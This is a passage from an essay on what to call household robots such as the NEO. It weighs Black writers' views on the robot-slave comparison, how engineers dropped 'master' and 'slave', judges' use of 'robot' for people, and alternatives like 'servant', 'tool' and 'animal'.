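All this is a good reason to pay attention to the workers and to Ackerman, but a weaker reason to reject the word "slave", because other words hide people just as well. When a company calls its robot "autonomous", customers have no reason to wonder who is steering it, whereas "slave" might at least make them wonder who is doing the work. The objection applies to any description that credits the machine alone with work that people partly did.

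Wagman and Parks describe a performance in which the artist Lauren Lee McCarthy made the hidden worker visible. She installed cameras and smart devices in volunteers' homes and acted as their digital assistant for up to a week, stopping only to sleep. She and the volunteers struggled to define their relationship. Customers of a remotely steered robot are in much the same position, except that they have never met the person watching their home.

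### Old excuses

Hampton does not want people to stop comparing robots with slaves. When Molinsky suggested that people could accept robots as servants because robots have no consciousness, Hampton replied that defenders of slavery had argued the same way, saying that their servants were not human or intelligent.

A claim that was false about people can still be true of machines. Slaveholders had overwhelming evidence that what they said was false. Several states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which would have been unnecessary if slaves could not learn. No comparable evidence suggests that a NEO has a mind. Hampton's reply is a good reason to check the evidence, particularly when the person making the claim profits from it, but it does not refute the claim.

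Twyman, a board member of the *Journal of Free Black Thought*, develops this warning. He goes back to *Letters on American Slavery*, which the American minister John Rankin wrote to his brother Thomas, who had bought a slave. The letters, which helped turn William Lloyd Garrison into an abolitionist, examined why white people accepted slavery so easily. They thought that a different skin colour marked Africans for servitude, they mistook the effects of oppression for a natural lack of ability, and they made money from slavery. Rankin thought this profit had produced every argument against emancipation.

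Twyman imagines people making similar excuses for the forced labour of AI systems: that the systems have no human form, that companies buy and sell them, and that too much money depends on them. He does not claim that today's systems are conscious. He also notes that Rankin could remind his brother that Africans and Europeans descend from a common parent, an argument nobody could use for a machine.

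The excuse about money deserves the most attention, because a manufacturer that has sold 10,000 robots will not want to discover that they can suffer, whatever people call them. Twyman's point about human form is also sound, though a machine's shape is poor evidence either way about whether it has a mind.

Louis Chude-Sokei, a scholar of Black literature and technology, goes further in Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation*. He writes that if machines one day become citizens, they will repeat what happened to Black people, whom slavery had reduced to objects and denied souls and intelligence. But the enslaved had always been persons. Emancipation corrected a lie in how society classified them, whereas a machine that acquired a mind would itself have changed.

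*The American Automaton* traces the low opinion of machines partly to racism. In this account, people admired automatons as religious or amusing objects until after the Civil War, when American inventors and writers gave them Black features and turned them into labourers. This history may well explain why Westinghouse's audience laughed at Rastus. But it does not show that people are wrong to think a NEO has no moral claims, because they think the same of a dishwasher, which has no race.

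Black writers disagree about the comparison. Benjamin and Birhane object to the image of the robot slave, while Hampton, Twyman and Chude-Sokei use the history of slavery to think about machines. Their disagreement is limited, because none of them wants companies to sell robots as slaves. Twyman's warning would also be just as strong if he never called a machine that exists today a slave.

### How engineers dropped "master" and "slave"

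In a note added to her blog post in 2021, Bryson wrote that her metaphor might now seem insane but had been common in electrical engineering and computer science, where a "master" device controls a "slave" device. Engineers have since replaced the terms in many places.

Ron Eglash, who studies technology and culture, traced the history of "master" and "slave" as engineering terms in *Broken Metaphor* (2007). The earliest example he found is from 1904, when the astronomer David Gill described a "slave" clock at the observatory in Cape Town. Britain had abolished slavery there seventy years earlier, so engineers chose the terms after abolition rather than simply inheriting them from a time when slavery was legal.

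Many users noticed the terms "master" and "slave" on their equipment. Benjamin quotes the media scholar Anna Everett, whose computer listed a "Master Disk" and a "Slave Disk" whenever she switched it on. Everett often wondered why programmers had picked words from such a shameful part of the nation's past, though she did not assume that anyone had intended a racial insult. In 2003 Los Angeles County asked its suppliers to avoid the labels after an employee complained about a video machine. Many people mocked the request, and most manufacturers kept using the labels.

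The change came mainly from software developers. In 2014 the web-development projects Drupal and Django replaced the terms in their database code. The programming language Python removed many uses of them in 2018. That year the database Redis also introduced "replica" for "slave", but kept the old command so existing programs would still work. In July 2020, weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, the maintainers of the Linux operating system told contributors to avoid the terms in new code.

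Hardware standards followed. In 2021 the chip maker NXP changed "master" and "slave" to "controller" and "target" in its specification for I²C, a widely used way of connecting chips. In 2022 the engineering body IEEE approved "timeTransmitter" and "timeReceiver" as optional terms in a standard for synchronising clocks, a task close to what Gill was doing in 1904.

Engineers lost very little by dropping "slave", and some of the new terms are clearer. "Replica" makes it clear that one database is a copy of another, which "slave" does not. Devices still controlled each other exactly as before, which suggests that people can drop the word and keep the relation it described, as Bryson did with her design rule.

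The precedent has limits. Nobody has shown that the new terms changed anyone's attitudes or made engineering more welcoming to Black people. Also, hardly anyone thought of a disk drive as a person, so engineers only needed words that described what each device did. But anyone who renames a household robot is also telling its owner how to regard it.

### Is "robot" any better?

Some critics want to drop the word "robot" too. Wagman and Parks prefer "machine", partly because "robot" has historically been associated with servitude. Hampton told Molinsky that "robot" literally means "slave" in Czech. That overstates the connection, because "robot" comes from *robota*, which was the work of serfs.

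A word's origin is a poor guide to its current meaning. The English word "slave" comes from "Slav", because medieval traders sold so many Slavic captives, yet few people who use it think of Slavs, just as few people who buy a robot vacuum cleaner think of Czech peasants. Unlike "robot", "slave" still refers to what happened to the recent ancestors of millions of living people, and to what still happens to people today.

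Calo's study shows a different problem with "robot", which arises when judges apply the word to people. He searched summaries of American court decisions for the word and set aside the cases that involved real robots. In the rest, "robot" nearly always meant a person without a will of their own. The summaries are only a sample of what judges write, so they show how judges use the word but not how often they use it.

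In 1950 a Missouri court ruled on a crash that happened while a teenager named John was teaching his date, Kathryn, to drive his father's car. John told her to turn one way and then the other, and she crashed. The father sued her. The court said that Kathryn had controlled the car as if she were "a robot or an automaton", so any negligence was John's. She did not have to pay, but Calo doubts that a judge of that time would have described a young man this way.

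Other judges have distrusted witnesses whose testimony seemed "robotic". Calo found that nearly all these witnesses were immigrants, mostly asylum seekers. Someone describing persecution through an interpreter, in a court with unfamiliar customs, might easily sound rehearsed while telling the truth.

In 1974 Judge Leon Higginbotham used the word "robots" to defend the humanity of Black judges. A labour union accused of racial discrimination had tried to remove him from its case because he was Black and had spoken to a group of Black historians. He refused to step down, writing that white judges did not have to renounce their heritage and asking of Black judges, "Should they be robots?" He later published a history of the law of slavery in colonial America.

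Calo concludes that the metaphor of a person as a robot is not inherently racist or sexist, but that judges should take care when they apply it to people whom society already marginalises. This is no reason to rename the machines. A judge who calls a person a robot treats that person as having no will, but the word is accurate for a NEO, which has none.

The judges' use of the word fits one of Bryson's aims, because it puts the blame on whoever is in control. But Calo warns that it could mislead judges about newer machines, which can do things nobody planned. He imagines a car that learns to save energy by starting its own engine in a closed garage, and the fumes poison its owner. A judge who thinks robots only follow instructions might look for a person who told the car to do this, even though nobody did.

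### Five other names

The choice of comparison can have practical effects. Calo notes that American regulators classed delivery drones as aircraft, which severely limited their use. If the regulators had compared drones to carrier pigeons, the aviation authority would have had no power over them.

"Servant" is the closest substitute for "slave", and Bryson herself wrote of "servants you own". But nobody owns a human servant, who can expect wages and can leave. Owners who take the word seriously will think the robot is owed similar treatment, while others may hear only a politer word for "slave".

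The problem is worse with "employee." Tau Robotics encourages the comparison by giving its robots uniforms and names, although the $30 an hour goes to the company. The word also makes it easier for the company to blame "Chelsea" for a broken lamp, as if the robot had been careless.

The robot ethicist Kate Darling prefers to compare robots with animals, because people have long used animals for work and taken responsibility for the damage they do. The comparison works well for blame, since a dog acts by itself but its owner may still have to pay. But most people think they owe a dog decent treatment, while a builder who follows Bryson's rule is trying to make a robot to which people owe nothing. People may not naturally make the comparison either. In a study that Wagman and Parks cite, participants grouped humans, apes and robots by similarity, and only 7 per cent put the apes with the robots.

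Birhane and van Dijk's view of technology as an extension of its user fits a robot arm that a surgeon controls. It fits less clearly when a NEO cleans the kitchen while its owner is at the office. If a 1X employee is steering the NEO, it extends the employee's body rather than the owner's.

Neil Richards, a lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, want courts to treat robots as tools. They warn against the "Android Fallacy", their term for treating a robot differently merely because it resembles a person. Wagman and Parks object that calling a robot a "tool" gives people permission to dominate it and yell at it. Their objection has some force if yelling at a robot changes how its owner speaks to people, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can wrong a tool.

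| Name | Ownership | Blame | Moral claims | Does it preserve the design rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | Nobody owns a servant, so the name is misleading | The household and the servant share it | Wages, respect and freedom to leave | Only if nobody takes it literally |
| Tool | Somebody owns it | The user, or the maker if it is defective | None | Yes |
| Extension of the user | It belongs to what the user is doing, whoever owns it | The user, which can hide the maker's part | None of its own | Yes |
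| Animal | Somebody owns it | Usually the owner, though the animal acts by itself | Protection from cruelty | No, because people owe animals something |
| Employee | Nobody owns an employee | The employer and the employee share it | Those of any other person | No |

"Tool" is the best of these names for the robots now on sale. It implies that somebody owns the robot, that a human must answer for what it does, and that nobody can wrong it, which is everything Bryson wanted "slave" to convey. It would be the wrong name for a robot that could suffer, and a manufacturer that had built one by mistake would have a strong incentive to keep calling it a tool. The name also leaves out the 1X employee who operates a NEO remotely through a headset, and a household should still know when she is operating the one in its home.
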